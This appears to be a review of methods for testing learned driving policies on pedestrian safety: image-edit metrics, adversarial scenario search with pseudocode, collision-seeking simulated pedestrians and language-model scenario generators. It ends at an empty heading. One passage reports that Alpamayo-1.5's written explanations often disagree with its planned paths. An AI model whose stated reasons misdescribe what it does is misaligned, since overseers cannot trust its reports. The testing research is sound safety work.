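where Δ means the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian removed. A is 1 if the plan avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't. C is the smallest clearance in metres, capped at 1. T is the time until the plan first comes within a metre of the pedestrian, as a share of the 2.5 seconds. S is the average clearance in metres, with anything above 10 counted as 10, and the tanh function squeezes its change into the range from −1 to 1.

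HS can range from −1 to 1, but even a good response scores well below 1. The braking plan described above scores about 0.5 if the child at 12 metres stands still.

Scaling is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and the deceleration needed to stop in time. It is positive if the policy responds more strongly in more dangerous situations.

Specificity is measured on cases where the pedestrian required no reaction, so the plan should stay the same after the edit. The score is SP = e^(−D/0.5), where D is the distance in metres between the two plans. A shift of 11 centimetres gives a score of 0.8, the lowest that Yang and colleagues accept. A policy that ignores all pedestrians scores a perfect 1, so testers have to read specificity together with hazard sensitivity.

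The lighting reading is the ratio of mean F to mean I. A value below 1 means the lighting change moved the plans further than the pedestrian did.

### Results for six policies

DiffusionDrive and LTF plan from a front camera and the car's own state, and DiffusionDriveV2 also uses LiDAR. SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models. The table gives the five readings on 236 nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore (170 for Alpamayo-1.5).

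| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
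| Human driver | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.13 | – | – |

Hazard sensitivity was between 0.00 and 0.10 for the six policies, compared with 0.57 for the human path. Seeing the pedestrian turned a collision into a safe pass about as often as it turned a safe pass into a collision. DiffusionDrive improved in 9 cases and got worse in 5, while SimLingo improved in 21 and got worse in 30.

The researchers ran a second test on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was stationary in most of them, so they also told the policies that the car was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. Testing six policies at the recorded speed and these two speeds gave 4,428 cases. The pedestrian was on the planned path in 787 of them. The researchers counted a response as genuine avoidance if the plan moved by at least half a metre and the average clearance grew by at least half a metre. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified.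 No policy's median change in clearance exceeded 3 centimetres.

When plans moved, they often moved closer to the pedestrian. At the recorded speeds, the plan moved in 121 cases. The clearance grew in 43 of them and shrank in 42. DiffusionDrive's plan seldom moved, but the clearance usually grew when it did. SimLingo's plan moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times.

Changing the lighting to a night style moved every policy's plans further than removing the pedestrian did. After the lighting edit, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and their plans passed 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2 planned to drive 8% slower, perhaps because the edit did not change its LiDAR input.

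A policy may detect a pedestrian and still not respond. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user in 95.9% of its simulated collisions.

### Short plans and misleading ranks

With an input speed of 8 m/s, DiffusionDrive's plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases and AutoVLA's in 32.1%. After the researchers removed the pedestrian from the images, the rates were 9.2% and 29.8%, so most of DiffusionDrive's advantage did not depend on seeing the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive kept that advantage because its plans covered only half the human driver's distance and often ended before they reached the pedestrian's position.

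Such a policy can still hit someone on the road. A plan that covers 10 metres in 2.5 seconds doesn't reach a child 12 metres ahead, so the test records no collision. But the car keeps making new plans and will reach the child shortly afterwards unless one of them includes braking. Retraining the policy to drive at a more normal speed could also remove its apparent safety, so Yang and colleagues recommend measuring hazard sensitivity again after any such change.

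Overall NAVSIM scores don't show whether a pedestrian changes the planned path. The policies' ranking on all 783 Singapore scenes was almost uncorrelated (−0.09) with their ranking on the 246 scenes near pedestrians. AutoVLA fell from first overall to fifth near pedestrians and DiffusionDriveV2 from third to last, while DiffusionDrive rose from fourth to second. Differences in compliance with the road map accounted for 95% of the spread in overall scores, so behaviour around pedestrians could have little effect on the overall ranking.

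*Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that NAVSIM excludes scenes that a car could handle almost trivially by keeping a constant velocity. This makes the benchmark harder, but it keeps scenes with sharp bends as well as those with crossing pedestrians. Restricting the score to scenes near pedestrians isn't enough to show whether a policy responds to them either, since DiffusionDriveV2 had the highest hazard sensitivity of the six policies but scored lowest on those scenes.

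### How reliable the findings are

Because the test is open-loop, a policy that misses the pedestrian in one frame gets no chance to correct itself in the next. The artificial speeds can also contradict the images. AutoVLA receives four successive frames, and frames from a stationary car conflict with a stated speed of 8 m/s. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the main result, since the avoidance rate at the recorded speeds was also 1.9% (1 case in 53).

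The clearance formula treats the car as a circle with a radius of one metre, although the car is about four metres long. A pedestrian touching the front bumper therefore counts as roughly a metre away. A plan that stops slightly too late can be counted as collision-free, so the collision rates are probably too low. The formula uses the same circle for the plans with and without the pedestrian, so it is less likely to hide a large difference between them.

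A shadow left on the road after editing could still reveal the pedestrian and make F too small, while a visible patch could move the plan by itself and make F too large. Yang and colleagues pasted similar patches onto empty road, which moved the plans 5 to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. Using only the edits that the detector confirmed raised the lighting ratios to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1.

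The lighting comparison is weaker than it looks because darkening alters every pixel, while removing a distant pedestrian alters only a few. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) tested a different policy with a fairer control, covering either all moving road users or random areas of the same size. Covering the road users changed the policy's internal summary of its intended driving 2.97 times as much as covering random areas. The patches on empty road suggest that the six policies also register the pedestrian, but don't reliably produce a safer plan in response.

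It is also debatable whether a plan should stay the same when the lighting changes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) tests driving software against expected changes in behaviour, including that the car should slow down at night. By that standard, DiffusionDriveV2 reacted correctly to the darker images. The three policies that sped up fail whether the plan is expected to stay the same or the car is expected to slow down.

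Yang and colleagues devised the hazard sensitivity index themselves, and its four equally weighted parts have no special justification. The human score of 0.57 is only a rough reference because it compares the human's path with a policy's plan made without the pedestrian, and the two can differ for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. The count of 15 in 787 is easier to interpret because it is based on two simple distances.

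With only six policies, one unusual policy can change a correlation considerably. SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, so the switch to real images partly explains its poor results on them.

To test whether their findings carry over to another city, the researchers fixed seven predictions from the 88 Boston frames before analysing the 148 from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The predictions covered five policies, because Alpamayo-1.5 was added to the study too late. Four predictions held: lighting again changed the planned paths more than the pedestrian did, the policies ranked in much the same order on exposure and on specificity, and SimLingo again collided most.

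Three predictions failed. The confidence intervals for hazard sensitivity reached 0.18 and 0.20 for two policies, above the predicted limit of 0.15, possibly only because there were too few frames. Only 60% of the individual readings stayed within their Boston intervals, while the researchers had predicted more than 70%. A measure of how the plan changes from the two edits align showed the opposite of the predicted relationship. A company could therefore use the test to compare policies, but it shouldn't expect a value measured in one city to hold in another.

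Fourteen frames were enough to show that lighting had more effect than the pedestrian on every policy. Yang and colleagues estimate that showing that a policy's hazard sensitivity differs from zero takes between 57 and 1,326 frames, depending on the policy. Their estimate leaves out SimLingo, whose sensitivity was almost exactly zero.

### Evidence from other edits

Guo and colleagues found more selective responses in SparseDrive, another end-to-end model, when they deleted detected road users one at a time from the network's internal data. Over 81 frames, deleting road users that could physically affect the car changed the planned path 9.5 times as much on average as deleting those that could not. In some frames, however, deleting an irrelevant road user changed the path as much as deleting a relevant one. The average also covers both vehicles and pedestrians, so SparseDrive could respond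 well to the car ahead but not to pedestrians.

A plan that changes when a road user is removed doesn't prove that the policy drives well either. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), removing all surrounding vehicles made the policies drive worse in closed loop, although an empty road should be easier. The policies evidently used information about other vehicles for something besides avoiding them.

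*ExceptionDrive* inserts hazards into real nuScenes frames. Its 3,181 pairs of images include people emerging suddenly, blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces. Each of the seven policies planned a path through the hazard area in more than 78% of cases. Impromptu VLA changed its plans most, by 2.20 metres on average, but its paths entered the hazard area slightly more often than those of ST-P3, which changed its plans by 1.57 metres. These results suggest that a larger change in the planned path isn't necessarily safer, but they don't include a separate rate for pedestrians.

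Testers cannot rely on a policy's written explanation instead of comparing its planned paths. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed the object that a model had named as the reason for its manoeuvre. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from a move to the right to a move to the left, while its planned path stayed about the same. On unedited scenes, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases. The mismatch was less common in AutoVLA, whose path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset.

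### Swapping the pedestrian for an object

Removing a pedestrian tests whether the policy responds to them, but not how much weight it gives to harming them. A policy that brakes equally hard for a child and a cardboard box would do well on all five readings. To measure that weight, testers would have to replace the pedestrian with a car or a box in the same place and compare the plans.

The replacement should match the pedestrian as closely as possible, except in the harm a collision would do. A policy may steer further around a car simply because a car is much wider than a person. A box of the pedestrian's height and width, moving along the same path, would be a better match. A policy may still leave more room for a person because people can change direction, so testers would need to include scenes where a change of direction could not affect the outcome. A separate detector would have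 to recognise both the pedestrian and the replacement.

The car must also be unable to stop in time, as in the harsher version of the van scene. At 8 m/s with three metres left, it would need to brake at 10.7 m/s², which is more than most tyres allow. Testers could put the child in the lane and the box beside it, then swap them. A policy that gives enough weight to harm would steer towards the box when the child is in the lane and stay in the lane when the box is there. The swap should not change the manoeuvre if the policy treats all collisions alike. Testers could then apply an injury risk curve to the planned impact speeds to estimate how much the choice of manoeuvre affects the risk of injury.

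A tester could run a version of this test on the policy built by Gerstenecker and colleagues without editing images, because its input is a list of objects, each with a class. The tester could change "pedestrian" to "static object" and keep the position and size the same. The result would be harder to interpret because the policy was trained only on pedestrians that were moving and static objects that belonged to roadworks, so a different plan could reflect an unfamiliar input. The researchers moved, added and removed objects but do not report changing a pedestrian's class in this way.

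As of October 2026, no preprint appears to report such a swap on a learned driving policy, though a company may have run one privately. The closest work is *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which trains an agent on human preferences between outcomes and evaluates it on 200 collision scenarios annotated by people. That agent was built to make ethical choices, so its results provide little evidence about whether an ordinary driving policy would protect a child more than a box.

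## Searching for scenarios in which the policy hits a pedestrian

Editing recorded frames shows whether a pedestrian changes the plan, but only for pedestrians a camera recorded. To find out when a policy hits someone, testers have to choose the pedestrian's behaviour themselves. In the van scene, they could vary the child's starting position, start time, speed and path. In most combinations, the child crosses well ahead of the car or after it has passed, so a search program looks for the ones that end in a collision.

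### The van scene as a search problem

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a child runs out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a running speed of 1 to 4 m/s. A concrete scenario gives each quantity one exact value, and only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator.

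Trying every concrete scenario is impractical. Five quantities with 20 values each make 3.2 million combinations, and at 20 seconds per run, one computer would need about two years to test them all. If the child can also change speed or direction during a run, the number of combinations grows with every time step.

Most search methods therefore look for

θ* = argmax [F(θ) − λU(θ)],

where θ contains the pedestrian's start, timing, speed and path, F measures how badly the policy fails in that scenario, U measures how implausible the scenario is, and λ sets the balance between them. F could simply be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, but then nearly every run would score 0 and the program would have no hint of where to look next. Researchers usually reward near misses too, through the distance between car and pedestrian. If they left out U, the search would soon settle on a child who appears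 a metre in front of the bumper, which is a collision that no policy could prevent.

### Looking for the most likely collision

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable collision under a model of normal pedestrian behaviour. Its inventors first used it in 2015 on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars, with a pedestrian crossing as the test case.

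At every time step, the search program sets six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, so a collision can result from unusual walking, a faulty sensor or both. The model pedestrian keeps a constant velocity on average, with some random variation. The program penalizes the chosen numbers more the further they are from that average, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance M, which divides each number by its normal spread before combining them.

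A neural network proposes the six numbers and learns by reinforcement which proposals bring the car and the pedestrian together. The whole loop looks like this:

```
GIVEN  simulator   contains the road, the pedestrian, the sensors
                   and the driving policy under test
       E           all states in which the car touches the pedestrian
       T           longest run, e.g. 100 time steps
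       var[1..6]   normal variance of each of the six numbers

network    <- random weights
best_path  <- none
best_score <- minus infinity

REPEAT until the scores stop improving:
    batch <- empty
    WHILE batch holds fewer than 4,000 time steps:
        INITIALIZE(simulator)
        path <- empty;  score <- 0;  t <- 0
        WHILE NOT ISTERMINAL(simulator, E):
            s <- position and velocity of pedestrian relative to car
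            a <- random draw centred on network(s)     # six numbers
            STEP(simulator, E, a):
                move the pedestrian with acceleration a[1], a[2]
                add errors a[3]..a[6] to the car's measurements
                let the driving policy react to those measurements
                move the car
            t <- t + 1
            M <- square root of the sum of a[k]^2 / var[k]
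            IF the car touches the pedestrian:  r <- 0
            ELSE IF t = T:  r <- -10000 - 1000 * distance
            ELSE:           r <- -log(1 + M)
            append a to path;  score <- score + r
            store (s, a, r) in batch
        IF the run ended in a collision AND score > best_score:
            best_path <- path;  best_score <- score
    adjust network so that high-scoring actions become more likely

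RETURN best_path, best_score
```

A run without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end, so the network first learns to cause collisions. Runs with a collision lose points only for unusual actions, so the best score goes to the collision in which the pedestrian behaves most normally.

Koren and colleagues tested a car that followed a simple rule rather than a learned driving policy. It drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) and slowed for the nearest pedestrian on the road, but ignored anyone who had not stepped off the kerb. The researchers compared the neural network with an older method, Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches. A score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

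| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Neural network: simulator steps | Neural network: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The neural network found more likely collisions than tree search in each case. The researchers say it needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but in the second case it needed 43%. For this comparison, they multiplied the average number of steps in one tree search by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in its result. In the second case, a single tree search found a collision after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the network needed.

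The second case is also the only one that revealed a fault in the car. The score was near zero because the pedestrian only had to keep walking. The car hit them because it did not monitor the area beyond the kerb. In the other two cases a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blame the pedestrian. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of responsibility.

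The score uses −log(1 + M) to approximate how probable an action is. This approximation can lead the search to favor a sudden lurch over a gradual drift that is far more likely under its own pedestrian model. Ten steps with M = 1 lower the score by 6.9 in total, while a single step with M = 10 lowers it by 2.4. Under the normal distribution that describes the model pedestrian, log-probability falls with M²/2, so the ten small steps lower it by 5 and the single large step lowers it by 50.

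To test an end-to-end model this way, engineers would have to render camera images at every step. At ten steps a second, 800,000 steps would take 22 hours for one starting position. Engineers would also have to disturb the images instead of applying the four measurement errors, because an end-to-end model does not receive a list of measured positions.

The original network had to be retrained for every new starting position, so Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) redesigned it in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. Researchers have since begun testing commercial systems, as in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

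### Using gradients instead of trial and error

Reinforcement learning finds by trial and error which changes bring a scenario closer to a collision. If the equations of motion are differentiable, a program can calculate this directly. The gradient shows which small change to each steering or acceleration command would reduce the distance to the car under test.

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to two policies trained by imitation in CARLA. One used a map-like view from above, and the other, TransFuser, used a camera and LiDAR. Up to four other cars acted as adversaries, each with a steering and an acceleration command at each of 80 time steps, so the largest search had 640 numbers to adjust. The program ran the scenario, measured the average distance to the nearest adversary, worked backwards through the equations of motion to improve the commands, and ran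 the scenario again. It also penalized adversaries that left the road or came too close to each other.

Moving an adversary changes what the policy sees and does, so the full gradient would also have to pass through the rendered images and the policy's network. Hanselmann and colleagues leave out this part of the gradient. Including it lowered the share of scenes with a collision from 82.5% to 75.8% with the same computing time, because each round took much longer.

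The shortcut matters more for the van scene than for cars at a junction. The simplified gradient moves the child towards the car but contains no information about the van, so it can't show that starting half a metre further back would hide the child from the camera for longer. The policy does react in every new run, so the program might still find such a position, but only by chance.

KING found collisions in more scenes than any gradient-free method, the best of which succeeded in 68.3% of scenes. KING's rate was 14 percentage points higher, which the abstract describes in relative terms as a "20% higher success rate". Plain random search reached 66.7%, which suggests that many of these collisions were not hard to find. A rule-based driver with perfect knowledge of the scene could not avoid a collision in about 20% of the scenarios.

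Adapting KING to pedestrians would require changing its equations of motion and its penalty for leaving the road, as well as the shape. The equations describe a vehicle that has to move forwards to turn, whereas a child can stop abruptly or turn on the spot. The penalty would keep the child off the pavement, where the van scene begins.

STRIVE, also from 2022 (*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*), keeps the adversaries' behaviour close to real traffic. Rempe, Philion and colleagues first trained a network on nuScenes recordings to predict six seconds of traffic from the previous two. The network summarises each road user's future in a short list of numbers and estimates how probable that list is. The search adjusts these lists rather than the steering commands, and penalises improbable ones.

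The recordings contain no collisions, however, so a strict limit stopped the adversary from colliding. Rempe and colleagues therefore relaxed the limit for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the car under test. Bystander vehicles still have to drive normally, while the vehicle that causes the crash has the most freedom to behave oddly. Even so, this vehicle accelerated about half as hard as the adversary in a comparison search without the traffic model (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²).

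STRIVE then runs a second search for a path that lets the car avoid the collision, and discards the scenario if it finds none. Against a rule-based planner, the first search caused a collision in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% before the changes, and the second found a way to avoid 86.8% of those collisions. The researchers had already narrowed 1,200 recorded sequences to fewer than 500 that seemed likely to produce a useful crash, so the 27.4% doesn't apply to traffic in general.

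STRIVE generates only collisions between vehicles, and the paper lists the absence of pedestrians and cyclists as a limitation. A version for pedestrians would need recordings of enough people stepping into the road, and such recordings are scarce. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by searching with a human-like pedestrian model.

Newer generators replace STRIVE's network with a diffusion model, which produces paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), the program steers the adversary's path during this process and repeats the process at every time step, so the adversary can respond to what the car has just done. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a test for end-to-end models that uses two runs. The first run records the model's path through ordinary traffic. The program then picks a physically plausible path for a nearby vehicle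 to interfere with the model's path, and the second run plays out the conflict with generated camera images. *OnCue* (2026) concerns scenarios with hidden road users and control over timing. The van scene is dangerous because of both concealment and timing.

### Pedestrians trained to collide

Researchers can train a simulated pedestrian to pursue the car from any starting position, instead of running a new search for each scenario. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposed training road users with a reward for causing collisions. *Suicidal pedestrian* (2023), cited in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), applied the idea to pedestrians.

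A reward for collisions alone, like a fixed collision penalty in training, is the same however severe the collision is. In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023) made the pedestrian's collision reward depend on severity. Their car starts at 7 m/s, about 50 metres away. It can't steer, and it brakes only when the pedestrian is on the road and within 10 metres. The pedestrian moves at 2 m/s and chooses a new direction every twentieth of a second. It earns 10/(1 + d) points for each step towards the car, where d is the distance in metres, and loses slightly more for each step away. A collision earns ten times the change in the pedestrian's momentum, which is mass multiplied by the change in speed.

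For comparison, the researchers trained a second pedestrian with a fixed reward of 3,000 points for any collision. The average change in momentum was 474 kg·m/s with the severity reward and 286 with the fixed one. The average was 376 for a pedestrian that followed hand-written rules of attraction to the car, with much more variation between runs.

Both trained pedestrians learned to wait on the pavement until the car was too close to stop. Braking from 7 m/s at 2.5 m/s², the rate given in the paper's text, takes 9.8 metres, so the car can only just stop for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead. The two pedestrians' paths differed only in the last few steps, when the one with the severity reward turned and walked straight at the car.

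That turn increases the closing speed by up to 2 m/s whatever the car does, so part of the extra momentum doesn't reflect how the car drives. The paper doesn't report the car's speed at impact separately. If the reward were calculated from an injury risk curve using only the car's speed, the pedestrian could increase its reward only by finding moments when the car brakes late or not at all.

The van scene illustrates the difference between the two objectives. Suppose the policy takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². From 8 m/s, it stops after 8.6 metres. If a child appears 8.5 metres ahead, the car hits them at 3.6 km/h. If the child appears 5 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 25 km/h, where the interpolated American curve gives a 10% risk of serious injury. A collision-seeking search scores both cases the same and may stop at the 8.5-metre case. A severity-seeking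 search continues to the 5-metre case and then to a child at 4 metres, whom the car hits at full speed.

By then, no policy with that reaction time could have slowed the car at all. The same search could also find a case where the policy fails to respond to a child who is in plain view for 20 metres. The impact speed is again 8 m/s, but this time the policy has a serious fault that an engineer can correct. The two collisions have the same severity, so a search for severe collisions also needs to check whether the car could have avoided them.

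### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can propose scenarios that an engineer did not think to include in the search ranges. The generator in *ChatScene* (2024) starts with a text description, such as a pedestrian who stands behind a bus stop, suddenly sprints onto the road and stops in front of the car. It splits the description into behaviour, road layout and starting position, then assembles a simulator script from stored pieces of code. It doesn't use the outcome of one run to improve the next.

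*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) adds that feedback and divides the work between two language models. A small model, the Student (gpt-5-nano), writes ten scenarios at a time and receives the results of the last ten runs. A larger model, the Teacher (gpt-5-mini), gives the Student a line of advice when progress stalls, such as to move one car into the tested car's path while another blocks its escape. The program calls the Teacher when either the collision rate or the average time until a collision has neither reached its target (90% and 12 seconds, respectively) nor improved since the last good result.

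The scenarios contain no pedestrians. Two other cars drive near the car under test on a highway-like CARLA map, and the Student gives each a speed and one of eight positions around the tested car for every ten-second stage of a one-minute run. Ten-second stages are much too coarse for the van scene, since a child walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds. In addition, the main comparison tested CARLA's built-in autopilot, not a learned policy.

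On average over two speed settings, 90.79% of the scenarios ended in a collision. The rate was 79.09% for PAFOT, a 2024 program that generates scenarios with a genetic algorithm, and 64.03% for ChatScene. Scenarios written without the Teacher's advice ended in a collision slightly more often (92.6% and 91.8% in the two settings) than those written with it (90.8% and 90.3%). Ghazal and colleagues point out that scenarios written with advice account for at least 77% of all collisions in each setting, but this reflects their share of all scenarios, which was 78% in one setting and 90% in the other.

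These figures are no evidence that the Teacher raises the hit rate. They don't prove that it is useless either, because the program calls the Teacher for advice when the search is going badly, and the Student might have done worse without it. A fair test would run the Student alone from start to finish.

### Why a high hit rate is a poor measure

A program that always places a child one metre in front of the car would have a hit rate of 100%. The rate also depends on the policy being tested, so a generator with a 90% hit rate against a weak policy may cause almost no collisions with a better one. Hanselmann and colleagues' search made each of the two policies they tested collide in at least 80% of scenes, but those policies also collided on about 17% of routes in hand-made scenes at busy junctions.

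The measurements by Ghazal and colleagues show that we can learn little from the hit rate. The table gives their results per 100 scenarios, with the tested car driving at up to 60 mph or about 48 mph. They call a collision avoidable if, during the last two seconds, the car had at least five metres of room to the side or enough distance ahead to stop.

| Generator | Car's speed | Collisions | Distinct collisions | Avoidable collisions |
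|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 60 mph | 91.1 | 90.1 | 36.7 |
| PAFOT | 60 mph | 77.7 | 50.1 | 24.0 |
| ChatScene | 60 mph | 52.4 | 51.9 | 12.4 |
| Teach-to-Crash | 48 mph | 90.5 | 89.8 | 72.5 |
| PAFOT | 48 mph | 80.5 | 53.6 | 24.7 |
| ChatScene | 48 mph | 75.7 | 75.3 | 59.5 |

When the car drove more slowly, Teach-to-Crash's hit rate hardly changed, but the number of avoidable collisions doubled. By this rough test, the car had neither the room nor the time to avoid more than half of Teach-to-Crash's collisions at 60 mph. An engineer looking for faults to correct would learn more from ChatScene at 48 mph than from Teach-to-Crash at 60 mph, even though ChatScene's hit rate was lower.

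Counting collisions per hour of simulated driving has a similar flaw. PAFOT led at 60 mph, with 162 collisions per hour compared with 128 for Teach-to-Crash, but its results varied enormously between runs. Ghazal and colleagues suspect that in a few runs PAFOT learned to place a car right beside the tested one, causing a burst of almost instant crashes.

The count of distinct collisions is also less informative than it looks. Two collisions count as distinct if the written scenarios differ in any position or ten-mph speed band at any of the six stages. That allows about 10²¹ scenarios, so chance repeats are practically impossible. A run also stops at the first collision, on average after 18 seconds, so the later stages never take place. Two scenarios with the same crash can therefore count as distinct because they differ in what a car would have done half a minute later. For both language-model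 generators, 99% of collisions were distinct by this measure, so the column mostly repeats the hit rate.

Rempe and colleagues grouped collisions by the direction the other vehicle came from and its heading at impact. For pedestrians, testers could group collisions by the side the person came from, whether anything hid the person, whether the policy braked, and the impact speed. Grouping helps because fifty collisions with children who emerge from behind vans on the right may all come from one fault. A useful report would give the number of groups with avoidable collisions and the impact speeds in each, alongside the results of a random search that used the same computing time.

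### What it means when a search finds nothing

When a search finds no collision, the reason may be a weak search method rather than a safe policy. Hanselmann and colleagues compared search methods on the same 240 starting scenes, with the same computing time for each method. Bandit-TD, which estimates gradients by trying small changes, found a collision in 71 scenes, and KING found one in 198. Bandit-TD therefore missed existing collisions in at least 127 scenes.

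A driving policy that passes the hardest scenario a search can find may still fail in easier ones. Engineers often test a machine by its worst case, but according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), this generally doesn't work for automated driving, because it requires a system that always picks the most suitable action. A learned policy may brake for a child who appears 9 metres ahead and hit one who appears at 14 metres, perhaps because the network responds wrongly to a hedge behind the second child.

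Testers can cover the easier cases with a grid over the few quantities that matter most. For the van scene, they could test 17 distances from 4 to 20 metres, 7 running speeds, 11 car speeds and 3 kinds of lighting. That makes 3,927 runs, or about 22 hours at 20 seconds each. A clean result means that the policy hit nobody at any of these points. It could still hit someone at values between them, so it makes sense to start further searches from the points with the smallest clearance.

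Neither method can find a failure that depends on something the method never varies. Zhong and colleagues sort a scenario's contents into five layers: the road, signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and weather and light. Many of the searches they list change only the moving objects. If a policy fails to detect children in dark coats or people in wheelchairs, a program that adjusts only walking speed and timing won't find the failure.

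Testers can check a search by giving it a policy with a known fault and seeing whether it finds the fault. Koren and colleagues in effect did this, since they knew that their car ignored people beyond the kerb, and their search found that fault. Rempe and colleagues similarly used a planner that could not change lanes, and their search found head-on and rear-end crashes that the planner had no way to escape. Before trusting a search that finds no collisions in the van scene, a company could delay its policy's braking by half a second in one kind of lighting and see whether the search finds the fault. Even if it does, finding no collisions with the original policy would not give a probability of hitting someone, because a search doesn't try scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

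## Simulating realistic pedestrians and camera images

Even in a well-chosen scenario, unrealistic simulated pedestrians or camera images can cause a collision that would not happen on a real street, or prevent one that would.

### Scripted, collision-seeking and human-like pedestrians

The tester gives CARLA's default pedestrian, the AI walker, a destination and a maximum speed, and the simulator moves it along a path, with some simple avoidance of anything close by. As Wang, Dogar and colleagues point out, the walker does not predict how vehicles will move or decide whether there is time to cross. It is useful for testing whether a car brakes for someone who keeps walking, but it doesn't show how the car deals with a person who steps off the kerb, notices the car and steps back.

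Pedestrians designed to be dangerous reveal other failures. The severity-seeking pedestrian from the previous section waits until the car can't stop, and Muktadir and Whitehead's 2022 jaywalker model can dash out, freeze in the road or retreat. These models show what the car can physically handle. But few people behave like this, and an engineer who removes every such failure may produce a car that brakes for anyone standing near a kerb.

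Researchers base human-like pedestrian models on findings about how people decide to cross. These models can expose failures in which the car and the pedestrian react to each other. For example, a car slows slightly, the pedestrian takes this as permission to cross, and the car speeds up again.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues simulated pedestrians with COMMOTIONS, a model of human perception, decisions and movement that has separate settings for each person. They compared it with CARLA's walker at their zebra crossing, using two cars that follow hand-written rules. The share of COMMOTIONS pedestrians who crossed ahead of the car rose from about 10% when the car was 6 seconds away to almost 100% at 18 seconds, much as in studies of real people. CARLA's walker showed no clear trend and had several collisions, mostly when the car started 10 to 14 seconds away, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrians had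 none. With only 20 runs per starting time, the test could easily have missed a rare collision.

### How a human-like pedestrian perceives, decides and walks

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian in CARLA. The pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away. A Kalman filter (a standard method of combining noisy measurements over time) converts its distance estimates, which contain random errors, into a position, speed and acceleration for each vehicle. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A change of movement takes effect 0.35 seconds later on average.

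The pedestrian learns from rewards, rather than a fixed rule, how short a gap in traffic to accept. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and up to 5 for progress on the way. It loses 120 if a vehicle hits it, 3 if one comes within three metres, and 0.2 for every second. Running and stepping back also carry small penalties.

If we ignore the smaller terms, crossing now has an expected reward of 40 − 160p, where p is the probability of a collision. Waiting ten seconds for a perfectly safe gap gives 38, so the pedestrian should wait if p is above 1.25%. But training also discounts future rewards by 1% per step. If a step lasts 0.3 seconds, a safe crossing ten seconds later is worth only about 27 points, and the pedestrian should accept a collision risk of up to 8% to avoid the wait. Few real people would accept that risk, which may be one reason the trained pedestrian has so many collisions.

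### Validation against studies of real people

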